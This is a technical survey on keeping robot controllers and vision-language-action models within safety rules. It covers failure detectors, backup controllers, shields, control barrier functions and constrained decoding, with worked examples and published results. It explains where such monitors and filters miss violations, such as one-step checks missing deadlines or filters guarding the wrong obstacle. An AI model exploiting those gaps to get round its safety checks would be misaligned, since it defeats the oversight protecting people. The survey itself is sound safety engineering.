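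A failure detector can score very well on recorded runs and still be very noisy in use. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a simple classifier on OpenVLA's internal activations. They covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut task success from 57% to 17%. Within the failed runs, the classifier distinguished steps shortly before the failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. The training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so this score is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform in new situations. When they shifted the image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC was 0.689.

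They then set the alarm threshold so that 95% of scores on unaltered images fell below it. The classifier still raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run on unaltered images. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed 43% of its runs under these conditions. Warnings were active in only 2.6% of steps, so a low rate per step can still mean several interruptions per run.

Ajith and colleagues report far fewer false alarms with RoboMonitor, which uses only the instruction and camera images to report the current phase, failures and completion. In 40 runs of a packing task on a physical robot, it detected 15 of 18 failures and never triggered a recovery by mistake. At 95% confidence, its false-alarm rate is below about 7% per run. The robot recovered from 13 of the 15 detected failures and completed 35 of the 40 runs.

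RoboMonitor needs labelled examples of the tasks it monitors, including failures. On recorded test runs, its average precision for failures rose from 46% with 52 labelled runs to 72% with 100 runs. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a general model that Google DeepMind released in July 2026, scored 33% with a few labelled examples and no fine-tuning.

Even a correct alarm may not be worth acting on. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates what happens if every alarm stops a simulated robot and restarts its task. Even if a detector recognised every failure immediately, restarts would waste more time than early stops saved once false alarms occurred in more than 2.0–3.3% of successful runs. Every failure in the data was a timeout, so stopping early saved only time. Keeping a robot away from a hot stove could justify many more false alarms.

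### What rules and failure detectors each miss

Sentinel probably would not have flagged FLaRe for driving straight into the bedroom for an alarm clock, because neither of Sentinel's checks tests the bedroom rule. SafeVLA-Bench found that many successful runs contain violations, so detectors that learn from successful runs can classify violations as normal.

A failure detector can catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a trembling arm or a robot that keeps pushing a chair in the wrong direction. A rule with a deadline can also catch lack of progress, though it may do so late. A violated formula shows which requirement was broken, whereas an inconsistency score shows only that the controller is behaving unusually.

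Running both kinds of monitor covers more failures, but their false alarms add up. The monitors can also share components. RoboMonitor's phases for the packing task are "pick", "handover" and "place", and a temporal formula could use them as predicates to check that handover comes before placing. A single frame wrongly labelled "place" during the pick would then cause a final verdict of "violated".

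## How can shields and backup controllers prevent a violation?

An alarm can prevent a violation only if it changes what the robot does, and the simplest change is to stop the robot. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* identifies which rules a program can enforce by watching another program and halting it just before a forbidden step. Such an enforcer can only enforce safety properties, which are rules that something must never happen. For example, it can keep the robot out of the bedroom by halting it at the threshold, but it can't get the robot to the charger by halting it.

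An enforcer also can't guarantee some safety properties. "Reach the charger within 60 seconds" is one, because time keeps passing after the enforcer halts the robot, and the robot breaks the rule when the 60 seconds run out. If the rule counts executed actions instead of seconds, halting satisfies it, because the robot never gets to action 60. Schneider's definition counts this as enforcement, although the battery still runs down.

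An enforcer can guarantee more properties if it can also hold actions back and insert others. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, prove that such an enforcer can guarantee almost every safety property and some liveness properties. Suppose payment software must follow each withdrawal with a matching deposit. The enforcer holds back the withdrawal but reports it to the software as complete, then releases both actions once the software attempts the deposit.

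The proof assumes that the enforcer can hold back an action while the program continues as if the action had happened. Ligatti and colleagues note that this fails when the program sends an email and needs the reply, or when an action's effect depends on its timing. Most robot actions have the same problem. If an enforcer holds back an arm movement, the next camera image shows that the arm hasn't moved. A robot's enforcer therefore usually has to replace an action at the moment the controller chooses it, which helps only if a safe replacement still exists.

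Stopping is often not a safe replacement action. A moving robot needs room to brake, and a drone that stops its motors falls. An arm that freezes while holding a pan over a hot stove leaves the pan to overheat. A robot that stops in a doorway may block someone's way out, and one that stops in front of a moving trolley may be hit.

### Handing over to a backup controller

Engineers developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to upgrade control software without interrupting the process it controls. In this architecture, a monitor decides which of two controllers controls the robot. The advanced controller, here a VLA, does the task. The backup controller only has to follow the rule, and it is simple enough for engineers to prove what it does.

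Let $R$ be the set of states from which the backup controller keeps the rule. The monitor must switch while the robot is still in $R$, and it has to allow for the time until the backup actually takes over. If $\Delta$ is the time until the next check plus the switching delay, the VLA may stay in control in state $x$ only if

$$\text{Reach}_\Delta(x) \subseteq R,$$

where $\text{Reach}_\Delta(x)$ contains every state that the robot could get to within $\Delta$, whatever the VLA does.

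A robot moving at its top speed of 0.6 m/s, with a backup controller that brakes at 0.3 m/s², needs $0.6^2/(2 \times 0.3) = 0.6$ m to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.1 seconds to respond, the robot can travel 0.12 m before it starts to slow down. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup controller at least 0.72 m from the bedroom. Some VLAs output 16 actions at a time. If the monitor checked only once per batch, at ten actions per second, the total delay $\Delta$ would be 1.7 seconds and the switching distance 1.62 m, which is more room than many hallways have.

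To meet a deadline, the robot needs a different backup controller, one that takes the shortest permitted route to the charger. At step 39, the home robot can still arrive in time from just under 4.7 m away, but one more action by the VLA could use up a step and take it 0.2 m further away. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup controller if the robot is 4.3 m or more from the charger. The fallback policy that Aksaray and colleagues gave their delivery drone works this way.

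The guarantee depends on $R$, the position estimate and the backup controller, not on the VLA. A weak backup makes $R$ small, so the backup takes over early and often. The designer also has to decide when to return control to the VLA. If the VLA is still trying to enter the bedroom, it will drive at the door again as soon as it regains control.

*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes a related method called model predictive shielding. In each state, it checks whether the system will stay safe under the learned controller and switches to a safe controller if it won't.

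### Computing a shield

A shield works on individual actions instead of switching controllers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a shield by solving a game between the robot and its surroundings. The robot picks an action, and the surroundings can produce any outcome that the model allows. The robot wins if it never breaks the rule, and the states from which it can always win form the winning region.

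Here is a flat with six cells. The robot can stay where it is or move up, down, left or right.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | A, dry | B, wet | C, wet |
| Bottom | D, dry | E, dry | Bedroom |

Every action works as intended on dry cells. The wet cells slope, so whatever action the robot tries, it may slide from B into C or from C into the bedroom.

The computation starts with $W_0$, all cells except the bedroom, and repeatedly removes the cells from which the robot can't be sure of staying inside:

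$$W_{k+1} = \{s \in W_k : \text{some action leads from } s \text{ only to cells in } W_k\}.$$

1. C goes, because every action there may end in the bedroom. B stays for now, since a slide from B ends in C, which $W_0$ still contains.
2. B goes, because every action there may end in C.
3. A, D and E all have a safe action, so nothing changes and the computation ends.

The winning region is A, D and E. The shield allows an action if all its possible outcomes lie in this region:

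| Cell | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A | stay, down | right |
| D | stay, up, right | none |
| E | stay, left | up, right |

Distance to the bedroom does not determine where the robot may go here. The robot may wait in E, right beside the bedroom, but it must never enter B, which has no door to the bedroom. The game also leaves out probabilities, so the shield blocks B even if the robot slides only once in a thousand attempts.

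With the charger deadline, the state would contain the cell, the number of steps left (0 to 60) and whether the robot has docked, which gives $5 \times 61 \times 2 = 610$ states outside the bedroom. The computation would also remove, at the start, the states in which time has run out before docking.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while a valve is open, and once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The rule does not include a 93-litre limit, but the game's shield blocks the valve from opening above that level because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres with no outflow.

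A shield can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. If the controller samples its actions from a list, the shield does this by setting the probabilities of unsafe actions to zero. Alternatively, the shield can check the action the controller has chosen and replace it if it is unsafe. This second method works with a finished controller that was not designed to work with a shield. If the controller ranks the actions, the shield uses the highest-ranked safe one.

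### What happened in the experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four simulated problems, with the shield active while the controllers were still learning.

| Problem | Rule | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | no crashes, at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | no crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s |
| Car driving round a block | no crashes into walls | 2 s |
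| Water tank | limits on level and valve | under 1 s |

The two grids count as one problem, and the fourth was the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out but must not surface without divers while it has enough oxygen. Stopping would break the bomb rule, so its shield has to move the robot off the bomb in time.

No shielded controller broke its rule, whereas the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded controllers also did at least as well at their tasks as the unshielded ones. The proof rules out violations when the model is right, and these experiments were set up so that it was. The model was exact on the grids, and in Seaquest the shield read the oxygen level from the simulator while the controller received only the screen image. The experiments therefore show that computing a shield is practical for small problems,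 but they hardly test what happens with a physical robot and an approximate model.

If the model is wrong and the surroundings do something it rules out, the construction counts the game as won. The shield allows every action from that point on, so an engineer should at least have it raise an alarm.

### Larger and less predictable surroundings

The number of states grows quickly. A robot and one person on a grid of 100 by 100 cells have $10^8$ joint positions, and the deadline multiplies this by 122. Könighofer and colleagues avoid the full computation by analysing only the near future while the robot runs. For example, the shield can analyse the next junction while a service robot drives down a corridor, because the robot has nothing to decide until it reaches the end. Other robots keep moving in the meantime, so the analysis has to cover every position they might have reached.

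Their shield also uses probabilities. For each option at the junction, it computes the lowest achievable probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps, and it blocks options whose probability exceeds that of the safest one by more than a set margin. If three corridors carry risks of 0.1%, 0.5% and 8%, and the margin is 1 percentage point, the shield blocks only the third. At least one option always remains, even if all are dangerous.

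Allowing a small risk at each decision makes the shield less restrictive but weakens the guarantee. A robot that accepts a 0.5% risk at each of 200 junctions has a 63% chance of at least one violation. The probabilities also have to come from a model of how the other agents behave. Könighofer and colleagues tried the method on a two-player version of the game Snake and could compute the shields fast enough during play.

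### Rules without a deadline

Blocking actions can't enforce a liveness property such as "keep returning to the charger", because no single action breaks it. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, present a shield for rules of this kind. It gives unsafe actions probability zero, as before, and makes helpful actions likelier the longer the robot neglects them. If the controller gives a helpful action the probability $\mu$, and the robot has passed up $n$ chances to take one, the new weight is

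$$\mu + \gamma n,$$

after which the shield rescales all weights so that they add up to 1. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how hard it pushes, and an operator can change it during the run.

Suppose the robot turns towards the charger with probability 5% and otherwise keeps searching. Five missed chances raise this to $0.55/1.5$, or 37%, with $\gamma = 0.1$, and to 84% with $\gamma = 1$. The shield also removes any action whose probability falls to a small threshold, so after enough missed chances the robot is certain to turn. The count of missed chances then resets to zero.

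Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded robot satisfies the rule if it starts in a state from which this is possible and the map of possible moves is correct. The proof needs no transition probabilities. But in many settings the guarantee adds less than it seems to. If the robot can get from anywhere to anywhere and gives every action a positive probability, it will keep returning to the charger with probability 1 even without a shield, though very rarely. In these settings, the shield adds control over how often the robot returns.

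In a test on 383 random grids, with 100,000 steps on each, a higher $\gamma$ led to more visits to the required region and a lower reward. The reward fell faster when that region was far from where the robot earned its reward. At similar rewards, the shielded robot made many more visits than a robot whose actions were just made more random. In a second test, a simulated lunar lander had learned to touch down safely anywhere, and the shield steered it to the landing pad.

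For a home robot, "eventually" is rarely good enough, and a rule with a deadline needs only an ordinary shield.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

Shields choose from a list of actions, but a robot arm receives continuous commands. A control barrier function is a safety margin $h(x)$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, with one condition on how fast it may shrink:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

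Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of the margin and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. (Some versions use a more general function of $h$.) Far from the boundary the margin may shrink quickly, and at the boundary it may not shrink at all. A filter computes the command $u$ closest to the one the model wanted:

$$\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{model}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

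If the model's command already meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone.

For the home robot, let $h$ be its distance to the bedroom. Driving towards the room at speed $v$ gives $\dot h = -v$, so the condition becomes $v \le \alpha h$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second and a model that always commands 0.6 m/s towards the door, this gives:

| Distance to bedroom (m) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
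|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest permitted speed (m/s) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Speed after filtering (m/s) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The robot slows down from 1.2 m onwards and never reaches the door. Simplex would not have intervened until 0.72 m, and would then have braked fully. $\alpha$ has to suit the brakes, because the strongest braking that the filter commands is $\alpha$ times the speed. Here that is 0.3 m/s², this robot's maximum. With $\alpha = 10$, the filter would not intervene until the robot was 6 cm from the door, and would then command 6 m/s².

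The same condition covers moving obstacles. Suppose the obstacle 0.4 m away is a toddler approaching at 0.5 m/s instead of a door. The margin then changes at $-v - 0.5$, which must be at least $-0.2$, so $v$ can be at most $-0.3$. The robot has to back away at 0.3 m/s or faster, so standing still would violate the condition.

An STL deadline requires a margin that changes with time. Suppose the robot starts 6 m from the charger and has 60 seconds to get within 0.5 m. Let the permitted distance shrink steadily from 6.4 m to 0.4 m:

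$$h(c,t) = (6.4 - 0.1\,t) - c.$$

If $h$ never becomes negative, the robot is at most 0.4 m from the charger after 60 seconds. At 30 seconds the limit is 3.4 m. A robot 3 m away at that time has a margin of 0.4 m, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it may move away at up to 0.1 m/s. At 3.4 m it must approach at 0.1 m/s or faster.

This barrier enforces the deadline but is stricter than the rule. A robot 5 m away at 30 seconds could easily arrive in time at 0.6 m/s, yet the barrier doesn't let it be that far away at that time. A limit that stays wide for longer and then falls more steeply would give the robot more freedom. For "always" over a time window, the filter has to bring the robot inside the required region before the window starts, then enforce the condition during the window. "And" adds another constraint, and two constraints can conflict, leaving no command that satisfies both. With "or",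 someone has to decide which condition to aim for.

### A safety layer on a VLA

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added such a filter to π0.5, a VLA for robot arms, without retraining it. Their system works as follows:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one object that the robot is most likely to hit.
2. An object detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras turn it into a cloud of points.
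3. The software encloses the points in the smallest possible ellipsoid and uses a fixed ellipsoid for the gripper. The distance between the two is the margin $h$.
4. At every step, the filter changes the VLA's command as little as possible, with $\alpha = 10$.

The filter takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, about one forty-seventh of the time the VLA needs. Hu, Liu and colleagues tested it in 1,600 simulated runs with obstacles near the target or in the way. Filtering both movement and rotation raised the share of runs without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%, and task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. Success probably rose because the unfiltered arm often knocked things over and then couldn't find or reach its target. On the longest tasks, though, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

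Collisions occurred in 31% of runs, even though their theorem guarantees that the gripper never hits the obstacle. The theorem assumes that the system has picked the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. But the vision-language model sometimes names the wrong object, and the software discards the farthest 20% of the points as outliers, which can cut off part of a real obstacle. The method also leaves the rest of the arm unprotected.

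Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and whatever it is holding. They build a 3D map of occupied space from depth sensors, compute a smooth margin over all the free space and apply the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm's surface. They also re-tested the VLSA filter, with stricter checks for real contact and with the correct obstacle given to it:

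| | No filter | VLSA | VLPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a collision | 23.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% |
| Task completed | 49.1% | 68.1% | 55.5% |
| Completed without a collision | 18.3% | 54.4% | 52.1% |

Full-body protection cut the collisions that remained under VLSA by two-thirds, but the robot completed fewer tasks. The share of runs that finished the task without a collision was about the same, so which filter is better depends on how bad a collision is compared with an unfinished task. Protecting the held object mattered a lot, since only 76.7% of runs were free of collisions without it.

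The computation takes about 8.5 milliseconds with a fine grid near the task and a coarse one elsewhere, compared with 262 milliseconds with a fine grid everywhere. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the filter on a physical arm that put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball got in its way. The margin stayed positive throughout this demonstration, which did not measure a failure rate.

Both systems enforce only collision avoidance. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes a two-loop design for rules about order and deadlines. A fast loop filters every command, and a slower loop, running about once a second, uses language models to translate instructions into STL and monitor the task.

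### Choosing between them

| | Simplex | Shield | Control barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model needed | states from which the backup keeps the rule | finite model of every possible outcome | how a command changes the margin |
| Rules | whatever the backup can guarantee, including deadlines | any safety property in LTL; liveness with STARs | margins to keep, and simple time windows |
| Computation | proof in advance, one check per step | seconds for small models, infeasible for large ones unless done online | a small optimisation at every step |
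| Effect on the task | task pauses while the backup drives | some actions unavailable | commands slowed or bent |

The choice between a shield and a barrier function depends partly on the kind of action the robot takes. A shield suits a controller like FLaRe, which picks from a short list of moves, while a barrier function suits an arm with continuous commands. A rule with several stages is easier to express in a shield, because the shield's state can record what has already happened.

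The mechanisms also differ in what happens when the learned controller keeps choosing actions that would break a rule. If FLaRe keeps trying to fetch the alarm clock from the bedroom, a barrier function will hold it just outside the door, and a shield for the bedroom rule alone may let it turn back and forth in the hall until the battery is empty. Wilkinson and colleagues saw something similar when their arm kept reaching for an object that the filter prevented it from touching. A backup controller that can navigate to the charger would at least get the robot there, but it wouldn't fetch the clock.

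## How can a pre-trained model's action choices be constrained without retraining?

A barrier filter or a backup controller acts after the learned controller has chosen a command. If the controller samples its actions from a list, a program can change the actions' probabilities before one is sampled. Researchers call this constrained decoding, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### From words to actions

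The technique comes from text generation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the output must follow a formal grammar, a parser reads the text so far and lists the tokens that may come next, and the software sets the probability of every other token to zero. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that this works with any model that generates text token by token, as long as the software can read the model's probabilities.

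Software can enforce a grammar by checking the text alone, for example to decide whether a closing bracket may come next. Enforcing a rule about a robot's location also requires predicting where an action would take the robot. The action "move ahead" is harmless in the middle of the kitchen but forbidden at the bedroom door. Kapoor and colleagues' software therefore needs a dynamics model.

Once the software has identified which actions to forbid, the arithmetic is the same as for text. Suppose the model gives "move ahead", "turn left", "turn right" and "move back" probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, and moving ahead would take the robot into the bedroom. Without that action, the remaining probabilities add up to 0.50. Dividing each by 0.50 keeps their ratios the same and gives 0.50 for "turn left", 0.30 for "turn right" and 0.20 for "move back".

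A program that can't read the probabilities can get the same result by drawing until it gets an allowed action. Here that takes two draws on average. If the forbidden actions had 99.9% of the probability, it would take a thousand, while the mask would still need only one pass.

### Checking one step ahead

SafeDec, Kapoor and colleagues' method, has a hard and a soft version. For each action, the hard version appends the predicted next state to the trace and masks the action if the extended trace violates the STL formula. Evaluating the formula takes about 10 microseconds per step.

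The soft version uses the robustness $r_i$ of the extended trace for action $i$ and adds a bonus to the action's score $z_i$:

$$\tilde z_i = z_i + \beta\, e^{\alpha r_i}.$$

Suppose the home robot is 0.1 m from the bedroom and has never been closer. Moving ahead would take it 0.1 m inside, so that action has a robustness of −0.1, while the other three have a robustness of 0.1. Moving back scores no higher than turning, because "always" takes the smallest margin on the trace, and the trace already includes a point at 0.1 m. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 10$, "move ahead" gets a bonus of 9.05 and the others get 11.05. The probability of "move ahead" falls from 0.50 to about 0.12, and the other three rise from 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 to about 0.44, 0.26 and 0.18.

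The robot in this example still has a 12% chance of entering the bedroom on its next step. Kapoor and colleagues accept such risks because the dynamics model is approximate, so an action that looks slightly unsafe may be safe. Raising $\beta$ lowers the risk. With the navigation model PoliFormer, both rule satisfaction and task success improved until $\beta$ reached 10, after which task success fell. With FLaRe, a larger $\beta$ improved rule satisfaction but reduced task success.

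Kapoor and colleagues tested both versions in simulated homes on three models, SPOC, PoliFormer and FLaRe, with four rules about randomly placed regions and 200 episodes per setting. They also tested a Simplex-like filter that replaces a rule-breaking action with a default, such as turning on the spot. Each cell in the table gives the share of runs that satisfied the rule, then the share that completed the task, averaged over the three models.

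| Rule | Unconstrained | Filter | Hard mask | Soft version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of certain regions | 75% / 82% | 100% / 75% | 100% / 77% | 88% / 81% |
| Stay inside permitted regions | 73% / 81% | 100% / 69% | 100% / 72% | 87% / 76% |
| Avoid one region until reaching another | 73% / 81% | 100% / 69% | 100% / 72% | 92% / 78% |
| Never return to a region after leaving it | 83% / 80% | 100% / 70% | 100% / 72% | 95% / 77% |

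The hard mask and the filter each prevented every violation in 2,400 runs. The mask completed more tasks than the filter in all twelve combinations of model and rule, by between 0.5 and 5 percentage points. Differences of this size could be due to chance in one combination with 200 episodes, but are unlikely to be in all twelve. The mask probably does better because it uses the model's scores to choose among the permitted actions, while the filter's default action is unrelated to the task.

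Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the soft version strikes the better balance, because it completes more tasks than the hard mask and still reduces violations. Whether it does depends on whether a task completed with a violation counts as a success. Averaged over all settings, the hard mask completed 73% of tasks, all without a violation. The soft version completed 78% and satisfied the rule in 90% of runs, so between 68% and 78% of its runs did both. If violations and task failures were independent, the figure would be about 70%, slightly less than with the hard mask. The same estimate for the unconstrained models is about 61%. If only tasks completed without a violation count, the hard mask therefore probably does at least as well as either alternative.

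### Why one step is not enough for a deadline

Looking one step ahead works for these four rules because the simulated robot stops after every action and can always turn on the spot. If it is outside the bedroom now, it has at least one action that keeps it outside.

Checking one step ahead is not enough for deadlines. Suppose the home robot has to be within 0.5 m of the charger by step 60. At step 39, it is 4.4 m away and facing the charger. Moving back would put it 4.6 m away at step 40, with 20 steps left, and it would need 21. The rule would then be impossible to satisfy, but the trace wouldn't have violated it yet, so a one-step check permits the action. The check doesn't detect the problem until step 59, when every action leads to a violation and the mask would have to remove them all.

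SafeDec therefore covers only rules whose violation shows up in the next predicted state. Checking every sequence of actions up to the deadline would cover the other rules, but with six navigation actions and 20 steps there are about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ sequences.

### Testing whether the rule is still achievable

For each action on the list, Yüksel and Aksaray check one possible continuation instead of all of them. They use a second policy whose only purpose is to satisfy the rule. The software simulates taking the action and then following the second policy until the rule's time runs out. It appends this simulated future to the actual trace and permits the action if the combined trace has positive robustness.

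For the robot 4.4 m from the charger, the results are:

| Action at step 39 | Distance at step 40 | Further steps needed | Steps left | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move ahead | 4.2 m | 19 | 20 | yes |
| Turn left or right | 4.4 m | 21 (one to turn back) | 20 | no |
| Move back | 4.6 m | 21 | 20 | no |

At 4.0 m, all of these actions would pass, and the model could keep looking for the TV remote.

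The second policy does not have to be optimal. Yüksel and Aksaray trained theirs by reinforcement learning, which gives no guarantee by itself, but the software simulates the policy's whole plan before relying on it. If the policy takes detours, the software restricts the model more than necessary, forbidding actions after which a better policy could still have succeeded, but it does not let a violation through.

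The next question is what probabilities the permitted actions should get. Yüksel and Aksaray choose the distribution closest to the model's own, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Let $p_i$ be the model's probabilities, $\pi_i$ the new ones and $S$ the set of permitted actions. The problem is

$$\min_{\pi}\ \sum_{i} \pi_i \log\frac{\pi_i}{p_i} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i \in S} \pi_i = 1.$$

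The constraint puts all the probability on permitted actions, so $\pi_i = 0$ outside $S$. Let $m = \sum_{i \in S} p_i$ be the probability that the model itself gives to the permitted actions, and let $q_i = p_i/m$. Substituting $p_i = m\,q_i$ gives

$$\sum_{i \in S} \pi_i \log\frac{\pi_i}{p_i} = \sum_{i \in S} \pi_i \log\frac{\pi_i}{q_i} + \log\frac{1}{m}.$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The first term on the right is the divergence between $\pi$ and $q$, which is smallest, at zero, when the two are equal. The solution is therefore

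$$\pi_i = \frac{p_i}{m} \ \text{ for } i \in S, \qquad \pi_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Yüksel and Aksaray derive the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. It is the ordinary mask, so the method differs from SafeDec's hard version only in how it decides which actions to permit. The remaining term, $\log(1/m)$, measures how far the rule shifts the model's action probabilities from their original values at this step. In the example with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, it is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

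### The guarantee

Yüksel and Aksaray prove that the robot always satisfies the rule under two assumptions. The first is that the robot moves exactly as the dynamics model predicts. The second is that the second policy would satisfy the rule if it controlled the robot from the start. The proof shows that at every step, handing over to the second policy would still satisfy the rule:

1. At the start, this is the second assumption.
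2. Suppose it holds at step $t$. Then the action that the second policy would take passes the test, so at least one action is permitted.
3. Whichever permitted action the software draws, the simulation showed that following the second policy afterwards satisfies the rule.
4. By the first assumption, the robot arrives in the predicted state, so the statement also holds at step $t+1$.

When the rule's time limit is reached, there is no future left to simulate, and the actual trace satisfies the rule. If the model finishes its task early, the second policy takes over and completes what the rule still requires. The proof does not assume that the model is good, so it also holds for a badly trained one.

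The algorithm stops masking once the rule is satisfied, which must mean that no continuation can violate it. With the rule "dock within 150 steps and stay out of the bedroom for 160", the mask has to stay on even if the robot docks at step 30, because it could still enter the bedroom at step 100.

### What enforcing the rule did to the task

FLaRe drove to the bedroom for an alarm clock in a home that had a second clock in the bathroom. When Yüksel and Aksaray imposed a rule that required docking and barred the robot from the bedroom, it docked, waited the required ten steps and then found the clock in the bathroom. A second rule barred the robot from the bathroom and required it to check the stove before docking. It went to the stove, then to the charger, and then found the clock in the bedroom.

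In a larger test, a robot had to visit three regions in any order within 180 steps and avoid forbidden regions while the pre-trained model searched for a laptop. Yüksel and Aksaray trained the second policy once with a method called TGPO and once with funnel-based rewards. They ran each combination 200 times.

| | Rule satisfied | Task, SPOC | Task, PoliFormer | Task, FLaRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
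| Unmodified model | 0% | 81.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Funnel-based second policy | 100% | 71.5% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| TGPO second policy | 100% | 59.0% | 85.0% | 95.5% |

The rise from 0% to 100% is less impressive than it looks. No model had information about the three regions, so the 0% is unsurprising, and the simulated robot's movements were deterministic and known, as the proof requires. The task results are more informative. Detours lowered SPOC's task success most, perhaps because models trained only by imitation tend to perform poorly in situations that their demonstrations don't cover. FLaRe's fell by at most 4.5 percentage points. As the second policy, TGPO lowered task success more than the alternative did for all three models, probably because fewer actions passed its test.

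### Masking differs from conditioning on success

The mask changes each step as little as possible, but this doesn't make the whole run as close as possible to what the model would have done. Suppose the model chooses first move A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. If it then continued without a mask, only 10% of the runs that start with A would satisfy the rule, compared with all of those that start with B. Among the model's own compliant runs, the share that start with A is

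$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1} = \frac{0.09}{0.19} \approx 47\%.$$

This is exact conditioning, which removes the runs that violate the rule and keeps the model's relative probabilities for the rest. A mask permits both moves because each has at least one compliant continuation, so A stays at 90%.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example from text. A model writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely, and the grammar requires a string that starts with 0 to continue with only zeros. Seventeen strings are valid: 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1. Exact conditioning gives 00000 a probability of 1/17. Masking gives it a probability of 1/2, because the first digit is 0 half the time and the mask then forces the remaining digits to be 0.

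Kapoor and colleagues describe exact conditioning as the ideal for robots too, but a mask doesn't achieve it. That would require weighting each action by the probability that the model's own continuation complies with the rule. *GrammarRL* (2026) calls this generally impractical even for text. A language model can at least discard a bad draft and start again, which would take about five drafts on average in the example with A and B. A robot can't undo a drive down the hall. Simulating possible drives first would require predicting every future camera image, because the model's action probabilities depend on those images.

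Researchers working on text generation have found partial remedies. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) credits Park and colleagues with grammar-aligned decoding, which approaches the exact distribution in the limit.

The robot still obeys its rule despite this difference, because a correct mask prevents the violation whether the run starts with A or B, but its performance on the task suffers. With the mask, the robot starts with A in 90% of runs, and in 90% of those the model would later choose an action that breaks the rule. The mask therefore has to intervene again in 81% of runs, often in situations that the model would rarely have reached without it. If A is the hall past the bedroom and B is the way through the kitchen, the robot keeps taking the hall, and the mask keeps stopping it at the bedroom door.

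### Models that generate continuous movements

Masking doesn't work for VLAs that use diffusion or flow matching, because they don't choose from a list of actions. They start with random numbers in place of the next few actions (a chunk) and refine them over several steps into a smooth movement. A program can correct the movement at the end, as the VLSA filter does, or during the refinement.

English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, correct it during the refinement. They use π0.5, which turns noise into a chunk of ten actions in ten steps. After each step, their software does the following:

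1. Add up the planned movements to predict the gripper's next ten positions.
2. Compute the clearance $B_j$ from the obstacle at each position and check that $B_j \ge (1-\gamma)\,B_{j-1}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a clearance of 10 cm may shrink to no less than 1 cm by the next position.
3. If a position fails, find the smallest change to the chunk that makes all ten pass.
4. Give the corrected chunk to the model for the next refinement step.

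The third step involves 30 numbers, three for each action, and takes less than a millisecond. Because the model goes on refining the corrected chunk, it can adapt the rest of the movement to the correction. On the simulated tasks that the VLSA filter was developed for, English and colleagues report:

| | No filter | VLSA filter | Correction during refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a collision | 18.7% | 77.9% | 82.8% |
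| Task completed | 50.9% | 68.1% | 81.6% |
| Task completed, longest tasks only | 35.8% | 43.8% | 76.8% |

The gain on the longest tasks is large. The method looks ten actions ahead instead of one and corrects the movement during refinement instead of afterwards, but the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. The software took the obstacles' positions from the simulator and protected only the gripper, so the arm could still hit things. On one task, 46% of the method's runs were free of collisions, compared with 78% for the VLSA filter, possibly because the simple shapes that represent the gripper and the obstacle underestimated the clearance needed.

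### Steering with robustness

For rules in STL, the robustness itself can steer the refinement. Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, train a separate network to predict the states that a chunk would lead to. The software computes the robustness $\rho$ of the predicted states and shifts the actions in the direction that raises it fastest:

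$$\mathbf{a}^{k-1} = \mu(\mathbf{a}^k) + \lambda\,\nabla\rho + \sigma^k\epsilon.$$

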